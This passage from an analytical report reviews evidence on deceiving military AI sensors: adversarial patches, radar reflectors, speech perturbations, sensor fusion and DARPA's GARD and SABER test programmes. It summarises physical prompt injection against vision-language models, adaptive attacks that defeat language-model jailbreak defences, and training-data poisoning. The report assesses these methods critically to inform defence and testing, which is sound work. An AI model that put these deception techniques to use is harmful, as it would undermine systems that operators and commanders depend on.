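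The calculation relies on an assumption, given in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. This is unlikely to be true. A vehicle travelling at 54 kilometres an hour moves only half a metre between frames. The light, angle and distance hardly change, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

Suppose the detector's result can change only once per second. The patch then has ten chances to fail in ten seconds instead of 300, and the probability that it hides the vehicle throughout is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, but in bursts of 30 frames about every 100 seconds.

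There is some evidence that outcomes persist. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) includes a simulated test of FCA, an older method that covers a whole car with an adversarial pattern. A detector scored 73 out of 100 on the painted car with the camera five degrees above the horizontal, 40 at 30 degrees and 3 at 60 degrees. On an ordinary car, it scored 99, 96 and 45 at the same angles. The paper's explanation is that a low camera sees the tyres, which the pattern does not cover. A drone circling at a steep angle might therefore miss the car on every circuit, then detect it almost continuously after descending.

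Correlation between failures can also hurt the attacker. Tracking software may ignore isolated detections, because many of them are false alarms. Suppose it requires three detections within five frames. If the attack fails independently in 1% of frames, only about one in 100,000 groups of five will meet that requirement, whereas a one-second burst of detections meets it immediately. Isolated detections are also harder to link. A vehicle travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres between detections 3.3 seconds apart. Linking them is easy on an empty desert road but may be difficult in town traffic.

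The time available for detection matters as much as the patch's failure rate. A surveillance aircraft can watch for an hour and wait for the patch to fail. The Ukrainian drones that Grossman and Goldman describe switch to onboard vision only near the target. If such a drone covers its last 100 metres at 25 metres a second, it has four seconds, or 120 frames. Even if frames are independent, as RAND assumes, a patch that works in 99% of frames would work in all 120 about 30% of the time.

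### Patch trials since 2022

Later teams report effects at greater heights than in the Jeep trial. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes tests on three cars, viewed from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3. In one arrangement, a printed paper patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres lay on the car's roof. In another, printed strips lay around the car.

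Woo and Lee divided the detector's average confidence with the patch by its average confidence without it. For the roof patch, the ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.343 at the lower height and from 0.208 to 0.746 at the greater height, depending on the car and the light. The strips gave 0.429 and 0.748 in two tests at the lower height, although they had been the stronger design in digital tests. Woo and Lee suggest this is probably because the strips only work when they line up correctly with the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

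This ratio measures the change in the detector's average confidence, not how often it misses the car. Suppose the detector's normal confidence is 0.9 and its threshold is 0.5. A ratio of 0.746 leaves an average confidence of 0.67, so the detector would usually still report the car. A ratio of 0.2 leaves an average of 0.18. If the confidence is 0.18 in every frame, the detector misses the car every time. But if it is zero in four frames out of five and 0.9 in the fifth, any tracker would follow the car easily. Only a frame-by-frame record can distinguish between these cases.

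Woo and Lee also tested random patterns digitally. The detector scored 56 without a patch, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the optimised one. By this measure, most of the fall came from covering the roof with any pattern, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the optimised designs. Their other measure supports their explanation better, since the optimised roof patch reduced confidence by 73% and the random one by 29%. The outdoor measurements may be older than the article, because Woo and Lee's table of them cites a 2022 conference paper by Du and colleagues. These measurements are therefore uncertain evidence of progress since RAND's study.

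*CDUPatch* (2025) describes a patch that works on visible-light and infrared cameras at the same time. Because differently coloured surfaces can look different to a heat sensor, the researchers trained a program to predict the infrared appearance of each colour pattern, then searched for one pattern that would defeat both kinds of detector. In digital tests, the patch suppressed 57–75% of detections when the attacker knew the target model and 45–57% against a different model. Plain coloured patches suppressed at most 11%.

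For the outdoor tests, the *CDUPatch* team put a 1.2-metre foam board on a car roof and filmed it with commercial drones. They tested the patch on a detector it had not been designed against. They reported that it worked at distances of roughly 10 to 100 metres and from all sides, as long as the angle between the car's heading and the camera was no more than 50 or 60 degrees. These results give only an effective range, and the outdoor evidence is mostly example images, so the tests do not provide the 99% figure in RAND's calculation. The digital tests also suggest a partial defence. Lowering one detector's confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the attack's success from 76% to 64%, but caused more false alarms.

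Thermal sensors are not necessarily harder to deceive than ordinary cameras. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59% success rate in physical tests of a "cold patch" against infrared pedestrian detectors. The patch uses large, smooth shapes because thermal images contain little fine texture. Its designers searched for the shapes without using the detector's internal workings, and tested them digitally on nine detectors. However, a pedestrian near a camera is an easier subject than a vehicle seen from the air. *AdvDyn* (2026) states that patterns designed for visible light are ineffective against thermal sensors because they change only surface colour. *CDUPatch* is an exception because sunlight warms its colours unequally, but its effect may weaken at night.

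Some reported success rates come from very small tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success in a physical experiment, but the vehicles were printed models 180 millimetres long, about 1/25 the length of a car, in scenes lit by a projector. The researchers had so few images that they considered the usual detection score unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had trouble reproducing some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

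People can also notice these patterns, which *VFACamou* (2026), a study of clothing meant to protect soldiers from reconnaissance drones, describes as an obstacle to using adversarial camouflage in the field. The clothing's designers tried to make a pattern that blends into the surroundings and still affects detectors as the drone's height and angle change. They report much lower detection rates on several models.

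### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar forms a picture from echoes, so an attacker has to change the echoes that reach the sensor. Zhang and colleagues studied corner reflectors, which are three metal plates set at right angles to send a pulse back towards its source. A reflector one foot wide is cheap and portable, and can produce an echo bright enough to obscure nearby objects.

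The team tested reflectors in simulation. They placed public radar images of ten types of military vehicle, from the American MSTAR collection, in larger radar scenes and trained a detector to find and identify each vehicle. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately it locates and labels vehicles. The score was 57 both without reflectors and with reflectors at random places in the scene. It fell to 32 with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors at the vehicles' centres raised the score to 56.

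Retraining worked because every vehicle carried its reflector in the same place, so Blue knew what to train on. An enemy who varied the number and position of the reflectors would force Blue to anticipate many more arrangements, and the study did not test how well a retrained detector performs on arrangements missing from its training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for the best positions for three reflectors, but their method had to try every possible location, so they used it on only a few images.

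*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), an Adelaide University study with US Air Force funding, made that search practical by using a genetic algorithm to choose the position and direction of four reflectors around a vehicle. The algorithm proposed 40 arrangements at a time, kept and recombined those that misled the classifier most, and repeated this 60 times. Because the attacker did not know which direction the radar would approach from, the reflectors faced different quarters of the compass so that at least one was always visible to it.

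In simulation, with the radar 4.5 to 5 kilometres away, these arrangements caused errors in 69.1% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Random arrangements with the same all-round coverage caused errors in 7.4%. Using eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. Knowing the exact viewing angle raised it to 99.2%, so results that assume such knowledge are a poor guide to war. The search was a white-box attack, meaning that it used the target classifier itself. When Lemeire and colleagues transferred arrangements between models, one transfer reached an error rate of 76.9%, but most were less effective than white-box attacks.

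The difference between 69% and 7% is good evidence that learned radar classifiers have a weakness of their own, beyond the confusion that any bright object causes, but it is weaker evidence that an army could hide a tank. The test counted any wrong label as a success, and every label in MSTAR is a vehicle, so an analyst who received the wrong label would still know that there was something to investigate. The simulation also left out radar shadows and assumed that the reflectors were placed precisely, and they have to be repositioned whenever the vehicle moves relative to them. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar recognition system.

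Zhang and colleagues also expect Blue to notice the bright spots with simple image-processing software and send a camera to look. Lemeire and colleagues reply that people find radar images hard to read, so an attacker has less need to be subtle. Their reply addresses detection by human analysts but not by simple software.

An attacker could transmit signals instead of reflecting them. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes an attack with limited energy, in a form that the researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, believe electronic jammers could produce. They say the method has potential for physical use but do not claim to have used it on a radar. The RAND team had already questioned the point of such attacks, because a transmitter that can insert false information into a radar image could deceive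 people as well as models, so Red would have no reason to restrict itself to noise that affects only a model. The Fudan design suggests a possible reason to do so, since a weaker and less noticeable signal may be enough.

### Disguised speech

RAND's third source of intelligence was intercepted speech. Blue uses one model to identify the speaker and another to transcribe the words. Red wants both to fail while its own listener still understands the message. The RAND team recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and added noise that it had computed with full knowledge of the transcription model. People could not hear the difference, but the model transcribed the altered recording as "continue forward".

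The researchers then compared computed noise with cruder methods on a model that identifies speakers of Mandarin. The model was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 75% when the volume was turned down, 70% with the computed noise, 56% with ordinary static and 32% with a lower sampling rate. Listeners could not detect a ten per cent cut in the sampling rate, but it noticeably reduced the model's accuracy.

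This is the study's best evidence that simple methods can beat adversarial ones, but the comparison is uneven because the computed noise was designed to defeat transcription, which it did every time, and the team measured it on a different task. The noise was also much harder to detect than the other changes when the team analysed the altered recordings statistically. Its practical weakness was transmission, because static ruined automatic transcription of both altered and unaltered recordings when the team sent them by radio. The team found newer attacks on speaker recognition promising, including one that reached 70–100% success through the air, though mostly in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker.

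### Combining several sensors

Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion, which combines detections from different kinds of sensor, to defeat many of these attacks. A printed patch on a vehicle does not affect a radar or a radio receiver. But the benefit depends on how the software combines the detections. Suppose a camera, a radar and a signals receiver each detect a real target 80% of the time, independently, and give a false alarm 5% of the time. A majority vote finds the target 90% of the time. If a patch cuts the camera's detection rate to 10%, the vote still finds the target 67% of the time. Accepting a report from any one sensor would raise this to 96%, but also raise the false alarm rate from under 1% to 14%.

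Red can remove one of the three votes without any adversarial technique, because a vehicle that keeps radio silence gives the signals receiver nothing to detect. To defeat the majority vote, Red then has to deceive only one of the other two sensors, the camera or the radar.

The RAND team illustrates the danger of poor fusion with an accident that involved no attacker. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The camera did not detect her until the last two seconds. Investigators reported that Uber's later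 software, which kept the earlier positions, would have prevented the collision.

By the RAND team's account, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem. The team recommends that software keep a continuing record of each object and match every new detection to it, whatever the label. In the Uber design, an attacker could have erased an object's track by making its label change repeatedly, without hiding the object.

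One of RAND's arguments for fusion, that adversarial attacks are limited to one kind of sensor, was already out of date in 2022. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects deceived a camera and lidar together and evaded every fusion system tested, and a 2024 attack in which a single object misled camera, lidar and radar. Both were experiments on self-driving cars, whose sensors all observe the shape of the same nearby object. They show that adding sensors doesn't guarantee independent evidence, but not that anyone can defeat an aerial camera, an imaging radar and a radio receiver together.

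*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examines fusion in the defence of a port against explosive drone boats. A shore camera identifies approaching vessels and a radar tracks them. In digital tests, patches on the hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the model. A simple cross-check defeats this attack by raising an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. None of the 420 patch configurations made the camera model label a hostile boat as harmless.

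Disguising the boat is more effective and requires no knowledge of the model. If the boat looks like a fishing boat, the camera system labels it as one, the radar detects an object there, and the cross-check finds no conflict. Reifschneider therefore compares the label with the boat's movement. Among boats labelled recreational that headed straight for the port at 15–20 knots, a limit based on how fast such vessels normally approach caught 94–95%, while a limit on speed alone caught 12%. An attacker can stay under both limits, but then needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles.

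The two checks together wrongly flagged 12.3% of genuine recreational traffic. If 200 such boats approached in a day, the port would have about 25 false alarms. An attacker can also approach indirectly and turn late, which may leave the defenders about a minute's warning. The study added simulated attacks to recorded vessel positions. It assumed that the attacker could not falsify the radar measurement and that the software always matched each track to the right boat. Matching could be difficult at sea when several small craft are close together.

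### Models that describe what they see

The detectors in most of these tests choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model answers written questions about an image in ordinary language, so it could tell an analyst what a vehicle appears to be doing. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes small changes to a picture of a tank that made such a model call it an ambulance. The attacker needed full access to the vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers, but did not have to run calculations through the much larger language part. The attack worked on several openly available models, but it was digital, so it faces the same obstacles to battlefield use as the early patches.

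Writing on an object can be a simpler and more powerful way to deceive a model. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put objects in view of the camera with written instructions that a model may treat as commands instead of as part of the scene. They tested ten leading models on question answering, planning and navigation, in simulated and real settings. The attacks had success rates of up to 98%, although the attacker had no access to the model and did not know what question the user would ask.

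RAND is sceptical partly because of the knowledge an attacker would need, but this attack does not require it. The 98% figure is the best result, not an average, and the test involved no military system. The lettering also has to be large enough for the camera to resolve, a problem similar to the one in the Jeep trial. A human analyst can read the lettering too, so the attack would be most useful where nobody looks at the image before the model acts on it.

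### How far RAND's conclusion extends

RAND's scepticism is most convincing for a moving vehicle with a small patch, watched from high altitude for a long time by several kinds of sensor. It is less convincing for small drones within 100 metres, where later trials report effects, sometimes on a model the attacker did not know. The evidence on both sides comes from few models. RAND tested a small classifier, three similar camera detectors and one radar detector, and much of the later work still uses YOLOv3, a 2018 model. Field tests such as those in DARPA's SABER programme would be a better guide to fielded systems.

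A larger limitation is that RAND tested only hiding. The team left decoys for later work because of time, resources and the sponsor's preference. Decoys could matter in the team's own scenario, because Blue's analysts review every positive detection. If a check takes two minutes, 300 convincing decoys would occupy one analyst for ten hours, and Blue may eventually stop trusting the model. Zhang and colleagues respond in a note that decoys give Blue new training examples. These examples help only if the sensor can record some difference between the decoy and the real object. Otherwise, retraining the model to reject decoys will also teach it to reject real targets.

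RAND found that cheaper, non-adversarial methods often work better than computed patterns. This makes the patterns less of a concern, but it doesn't make the models more trustworthy, because the cheaper methods deceive them too.

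## Government test programmes: DARPA's GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded two programmes on deceiving machine learning. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which wound down in 2024, funded defences and tested them mostly on public data. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), launched in 2025, funds a red team to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones in field exercises. The solicitations DARPA published to attract bids detail both programmes' aims, rules and scoring. They are good evidence of what DARPA chose to test and what it left out, but they contain no results.

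### The defences GARD asked for

The solicitation for the first programme, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race in which attackers had the advantage. One group would publish a defence against a known attack, and another would publish an attack that got past it. Adversarial training, a promising defence at the time, protects against changes within a set limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. An attacker can still get through by altering the picture in some other way, such as adding a sticker that changes a few pixels a great deal. DARPA therefore refused to fund work aimed only at specific attacks and asked for defences that would work against broad classes of them.

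Some teams were to study why models are vulnerable and build defences, and another was to build the testbed. DARPA barred organisations from doing both, so that none would evaluate its own defences. A separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios.

The plan ran for 48 months in three phases. In the first year, the defences had to protect models that used a single sensor. The next 18 months added several sensors of the same kind, along with black-box attacks. The last 18 months combined different kinds of sensor, such as sound with video, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. Every team building practical defences had to work on photographs and on either sound or video. The photograph collections had to be at least as large as ImageNet, which holds more than a million images. One task was to recognise which of 20 people with the same accent was speaking. Each phase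 also had to include at least one test in the physical world.

DARPA wanted the tests to include "blind" attacks, its name for hidden-box attacks, which researchers had rarely considered. These attacks can defeat a defence that relies only on keeping the model secret.

The solicitation ruled out attacks on military systems and any extension to military data, because GARD was basic research. Even if a defence scored well in GARD, somebody would therefore have to test it on a radar classifier or a targeting system to know whether it worked there. DARPA also told researchers to use published attacks rather than invent their own.

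### How GARD scored a defence

GARD's main score, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM), measures how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defence wins back:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, and a new defence raises it to 50%. The defence recovers 40 of the 80 points lost, so it scores 0.5. A perfect defence scores 1. A second score compares the new defence with an existing one by replacing N with the existing defence's accuracy under attack. If the existing defence's accuracy is 40%, the new defence scores 40/30, or about 1.3.

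For photographs, DARPA set first-phase targets of 0.3 on the first score and 1.3 on the second, rising to 0.95 and 3 in the last phase. For sound and video, the final target on the second score was 100. Even a defence that won back all the lost accuracy could reach 100 only if the existing defence won back no more than 1% of it, so a very high second score would partly reflect how weak the existing defence was.

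The targets are also worded ambiguously. DARPA wanted them to be "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs. This could mean that nine samples in ten must reach the target, or only one in ten.

### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The testbed, Armory, is software that runs the same test on different defences. The tester first chooses a scenario, which sets the task, the data, what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change. Armory loads the model with its defence attached and records the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. It then runs an attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences.

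ART wraps the model in a standard interface so that any attack in the library can get the model's output and, in a white-box test, the gradient of the loss. After the attack alters the inputs, Armory feeds them to the defended model, records the accuracy again and computes the scores. Another laboratory can repeat the test, or change one setting and see whether the defence still works.

ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code. According to DARPA (2021), researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built a set of public tools around it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, supplied data and scenarios for Armory. The set includes APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical adversarial patches. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences built on common ideas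 that are known to fail, so researchers can practise finding the faults.

Bruce Draper, then GARD's manager, justified the open release by comparing it with cryptography, where public attempts to break systems have led to better ones. Cryptographers normally assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret. The comparison is a good argument for letting outsiders test defences, but it does not imply that a strong defence exists. Attackers can also use the library, a risk that governments face whenever they disclose a weakness.

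### Attackers who know the defence

A GARD score depends on the attack the tester uses. The developer of the model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 10% under attack might add a step that rounds every pixel to a coarser brightness scale. If the tester reuses the altered pictures that fooled the undefended model, accuracy might be 85%, giving a DFOM of 0.94. An attacker who knows about the rounding could then build new pictures that cut accuracy to 15%, lowering the DFOM of the same defence to 0.06.

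In an adaptive evaluation, the tester assumes that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Rounding pixel values can look like a strong defence in a careless test. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method then has no direction to move the pixel, and the attack fails even though the model is as vulnerable as before. An adaptive attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's output but ignore it when computing the gradient.

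If a defence changes each picture at random before the model processes it, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes, much as patch designers average over angles and lighting. If a second model screens inputs for signs of attack, the attacker adds that model's score to the loss and searches for a picture that fools both models.

Many published defences have failed such tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. It broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues' *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated 13 defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively, but not with strong enough attacks.

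Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in its input. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The systems tested were not military, and the attackers could try repeatedly, which an army facing a foreign system usually cannot do.

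GARD's rule against inventing attacks is hard to reconcile with adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence using attacks designed against it. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to a scenario, for example to work in the physical world. The solicitation is unclear on whether an attack built against a specific GARD defence would count as new. If it did, a defence could meet its target without anyone having designed an attack against it. Google's test dummies gave researchers practice in examining defences more critically, but a defence that everyone knows to be broken is easier to break than a new one of their own.

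### What GARD delivered

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, announced that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which helps the Defense Department adopt AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he did not name the tools. He said the CDAO could customise them for military use, which suggests that they were not yet protecting any particular weapon. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

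Turek also claimed that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, but the report of his remarks gives no figures. DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the public tools but no scores against the 2019 targets. Even a defence that scores better than any other may still fail often.

The word "guaranteeing" in GARD's name implied more than the programme's targets required. A mathematical guarantee is a proof that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's output. Researchers can prove this for some models, but each proof covers only the changes it defines, so a proof about small shifts in every pixel offers no assurance about a sticker or a coat of paint. In the solicitation, DARPA asked theorists for limits on performance under stated threats, but also mentioned research suggesting that attacks on deep networks might be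 inevitable. A DFOM of 0.95 is a measurement and gives no assurance about untried attacks. On this evidence, GARD produced better ways to test defences but has not been shown to guarantee robustness.

### Why DARPA moved to field exercises

DARPA announced SABER on 29 January 2025, less than a year after Turek's remarks (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). Its manager was Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer whose 2022 briefing described military AI as a chain from sensor to decision. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

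The solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), attributes the gap to how researchers test attacks. They usually assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can control its input exactly. On a battlefield, an attacker has to obtain those weights, and a patch has to work despite glare, weather and a moving camera. RAND's drone trial had already shown how much effectiveness a patch can lose outdoors.

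DARPA treats the earlier research as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. That is reasonable for a single technique, because a printed patch will rarely work better in rain than as an image file. The assumption is less safe when an attacker combines techniques. Stealing a model's weights turns a black-box problem into a white-box one, and jamming one sensor leaves fewer to deceive. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says researchers had not fully explored such combinations.

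SABER's red team can use physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for bidders, marks eight places where an attack could enter a drone's system, from the surroundings it films to the database that stores its training pictures. The solicitation gives the example of poisoning such a database so that the model fails in one kind of terrain but still performs well on the test range. An army would not discover the problem until it sent the vehicle to that terrain.

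Attacks in SABER must affect an AI component. Hacking into a vehicle to change its model's weights, so that the model steers badly, is within scope, but taking over the steering directly is not. This rule keeps the programme from becoming an ordinary hacking exercise, but SABER will therefore not test whether hacking the steering would have been easier.

### The vehicles and their sensors

In the first exercise, the red team attacks a ground vehicle as it drives itself across country to a chosen point. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, radar and lidar. A bidder who asked about the sensors assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. DARPA did not confirm this in its reply, published in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), but told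 bidders to plan for effects on several sensors.

The second exercise uses a small rotary-wing drone with a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor. Its developers are adding AI so that it can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after electronic warfare has cut off its human controller. Grossman and Goldman describe Ukrainian drones in this situation. According to Bastian, the ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so the red team can guess where to put an object, whereas the drone can approach from any direction but has fewer sensors to check against each other.

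The main measure for the ground vehicle is its average speed, which the red team tries to reduce. Speed is easy to measure and reflects a kind of attack that RAND's tests of hiding left out. A vehicle tricked into detecting obstacles that are not there will brake or take detours. But speed is a poor measure of danger, because a vehicle that fails to detect a real ditch may keep a high average speed until it drives into the ditch. For the drone, the measure is how often it completes its mission, which is closer to what a commander cares about.

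DARPA will also consider decisions by a person "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can intervene. An attack that changes a label but does not affect the mission should therefore earn little credit. The programme excludes generative AI, such as the large language models that might advise a commander. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that Bastian thought this useful because industry was already testing language models, but not the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield vehicles.

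### What the attackers know

DARPA states in the solicitation that the red team will not receive passwords, model weights or hidden access to sensors in advance. It adds in the FAQ that the exercises will compare four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box. The two statements are compatible if the red team starts with little access and receives more for particular runs.

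This comparison of hidden-box and white-box attacks could be SABER's most useful result. Keeping the model secret barely helped in RAND's test on tiny images, perhaps because the attacker's substitute model was unusually similar to the target. A military vehicle with several sensors, and models trained on data outsiders have never had, is a fairer test of how much protection secrecy gives. If only white-box attacks succeed in the field, the Pentagon should spend more on guarding its models, but if hidden-box attacks succeed too, guarding them will not be enough.

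The rules on poisoning are similarly realistic. A bidder asked whether the vehicle's developers, the blue team, would have to train their model on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA did not guarantee this, but it promised to test poisoned data pipelines. Laboratory studies often start with the poisoned data already in the training set, so they skip the step of getting it there, which may be the hardest part for an enemy.

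The FAQ is less definite about how the blue team will respond. It rules out a back-and-forth between the two sides during the assessments but says there will be experiments on how noticeable the attacks are. In war, a crew that noticed its vehicle behaving oddly might clean a camera, change the route or drive manually. An exercise without these responses would make the attacks look more effective than they are.

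### A score for the red team

GARD scored the defence, whereas SABER scores the attackers. Their AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE) score combines the damage an attack does with the time and money it takes:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower value means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1 and reflect the exercise's priorities. Each exercise has four experiments. The first uses only existing tools and sets a baseline, and DARPA expects the later ones to beat it by 10%, 20% and 40%.

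Including time and cost makes military sense, because a perfect attack that takes a year to prepare may be useless. But it makes a single score hard to interpret. Suppose the three weights are equal, and in the first experiment the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed while the red team's time and cost are each 0.5. The ARTE score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The red team can raise this by 40% without slowing the vehicle more, by cutting time and cost to just under half their original values. SABER could therefore meet its 40% target without attacks becoming more damaging. Readers would need the value of P to judge the risk to the vehicle.

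One of Bastian's slides defines P differently for the drone, as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. Taken literally, this would reward weak attacks, because a lower P is a better score. If the drone normally succeeds 90% of the time, an attack that makes it fail 70% of the time gives a P of 0.78, and one that makes it fail 20% of the time gives 0.22. The solicitation's definition avoids this problem, so the slide probably contains a mistake.

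The number of test runs will also matter, since each experiment lasts only about a week. Suppose the drone completes 18 of 20 missions without interference and 14 of 20 under attack. If the attack had no effect and the true success rate was 80% in both conditions, a drop at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in twelve. The red team would also choose among many attacks, and the best of several useless ones can look effective in a small sample.

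### Contracts, schedule and secrecy

SABER's 24-month schedule allows four months for preparation, nine for each exercise, and two for writing up. DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the known contracts are later. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists a Lockheed Martin contract from the same month, worth up to $4.7 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

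If the schedule runs from February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise began around June and will continue into early 2027, and the drone exercise will follow and end late that year. Public news so far has been about contracts, and no results from the exercises seem to have been published. People outside the programme don't yet know whether laboratory attacks work on these vehicles.

SABER's results may never be fully public. GARD's products included publications and source code, but DARPA must review and approve any SABER paper before submission, and everyone at the exercises needs a clearance at SECRET level or higher. The guide that explains which facts are secret goes only to eligible organisations that request it. This secrecy has a good reason, since SABER tests systems that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, and a published weakness would help an enemy attack them.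 But it also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the work and for other developers to learn of a flaw they share.

### Could the tools serve offence?

DARPA presents SABER as a way to make American systems trustworthy. In the longer term, it aims to set up a standing process for testing AI, like the one the Pentagon already has for cybersecurity, with trained staff, test sites and a program that recommends which attacks to try. Press coverage has followed this defensive framing, as in the Military & Aerospace Electronics headline *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Kitware likewise describes its work partly as developing techniques to protect against attacks.

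The contractors' main task is nevertheless to build attacks. When a bidder asked whether SABER would also cover defences, DARPA answered that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense". The red team will give the blue team feedback, but making the blue team's vehicle more robust is outside the programme's scope, so somebody else will have to pay for any fixes.

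When another bidder asked about ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". It also expressed interest in "generic" attacks that work on a variety of systems, which are the most likely to work on a foreign drone. The organisations it expects to take over the results include the Pentagon's operational test office and an army office that supports testing and training, both natural users of a red team, as well as Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations and defends networks. Bastian named the National Security Agency as another partner in his interview with SIGNAL Media.

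None of this shows that the United States has used, or plans to use, a SABER tool against anyone, since any realistic red team needs an attacker's methods. Not every method will work on a foreign target, either. A patch designed with full knowledge of an American drone may do nothing to a Chinese one. Attacks that succeed in the hidden-box runs have the clearest offensive value, because the red team knows about as little as it would about an enemy's system. Those attacks would also expose the weaknesses that American developers most need to repair, because an enemy could exploit them without first stealing information about the system.

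## Experiments on decision-support systems, language models and game-playing agents

DARPA excluded generative AI from SABER, so the public evidence about deceiving the software that advises commanders comes mostly from civilian research. The systems tested in the published experiments are language models and game-playing programs that anyone can buy or download, and none is a fielded military system. Even Strom's thesis for the Marine Corps, which compares evasion with poisoning, used simulated data for both.

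The civilian results still matter to armed forces, whose tools may resemble commercial ones. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* cites a former senior US official who said the government's internal AI tools are not necessarily very different from products on the market. A weakness in a commercial model may therefore reappear in a military system built on it. Whether it does any harm there depends partly on the surrounding software, the data and the staff's procedures, which will differ from those in civilian use.

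### How open sources reach a commander

CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used a decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, to show that 20 people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the number of incoming reports stayed the same, each person would be responsible for a hundred times as many and would have less time to check the reports' sources.

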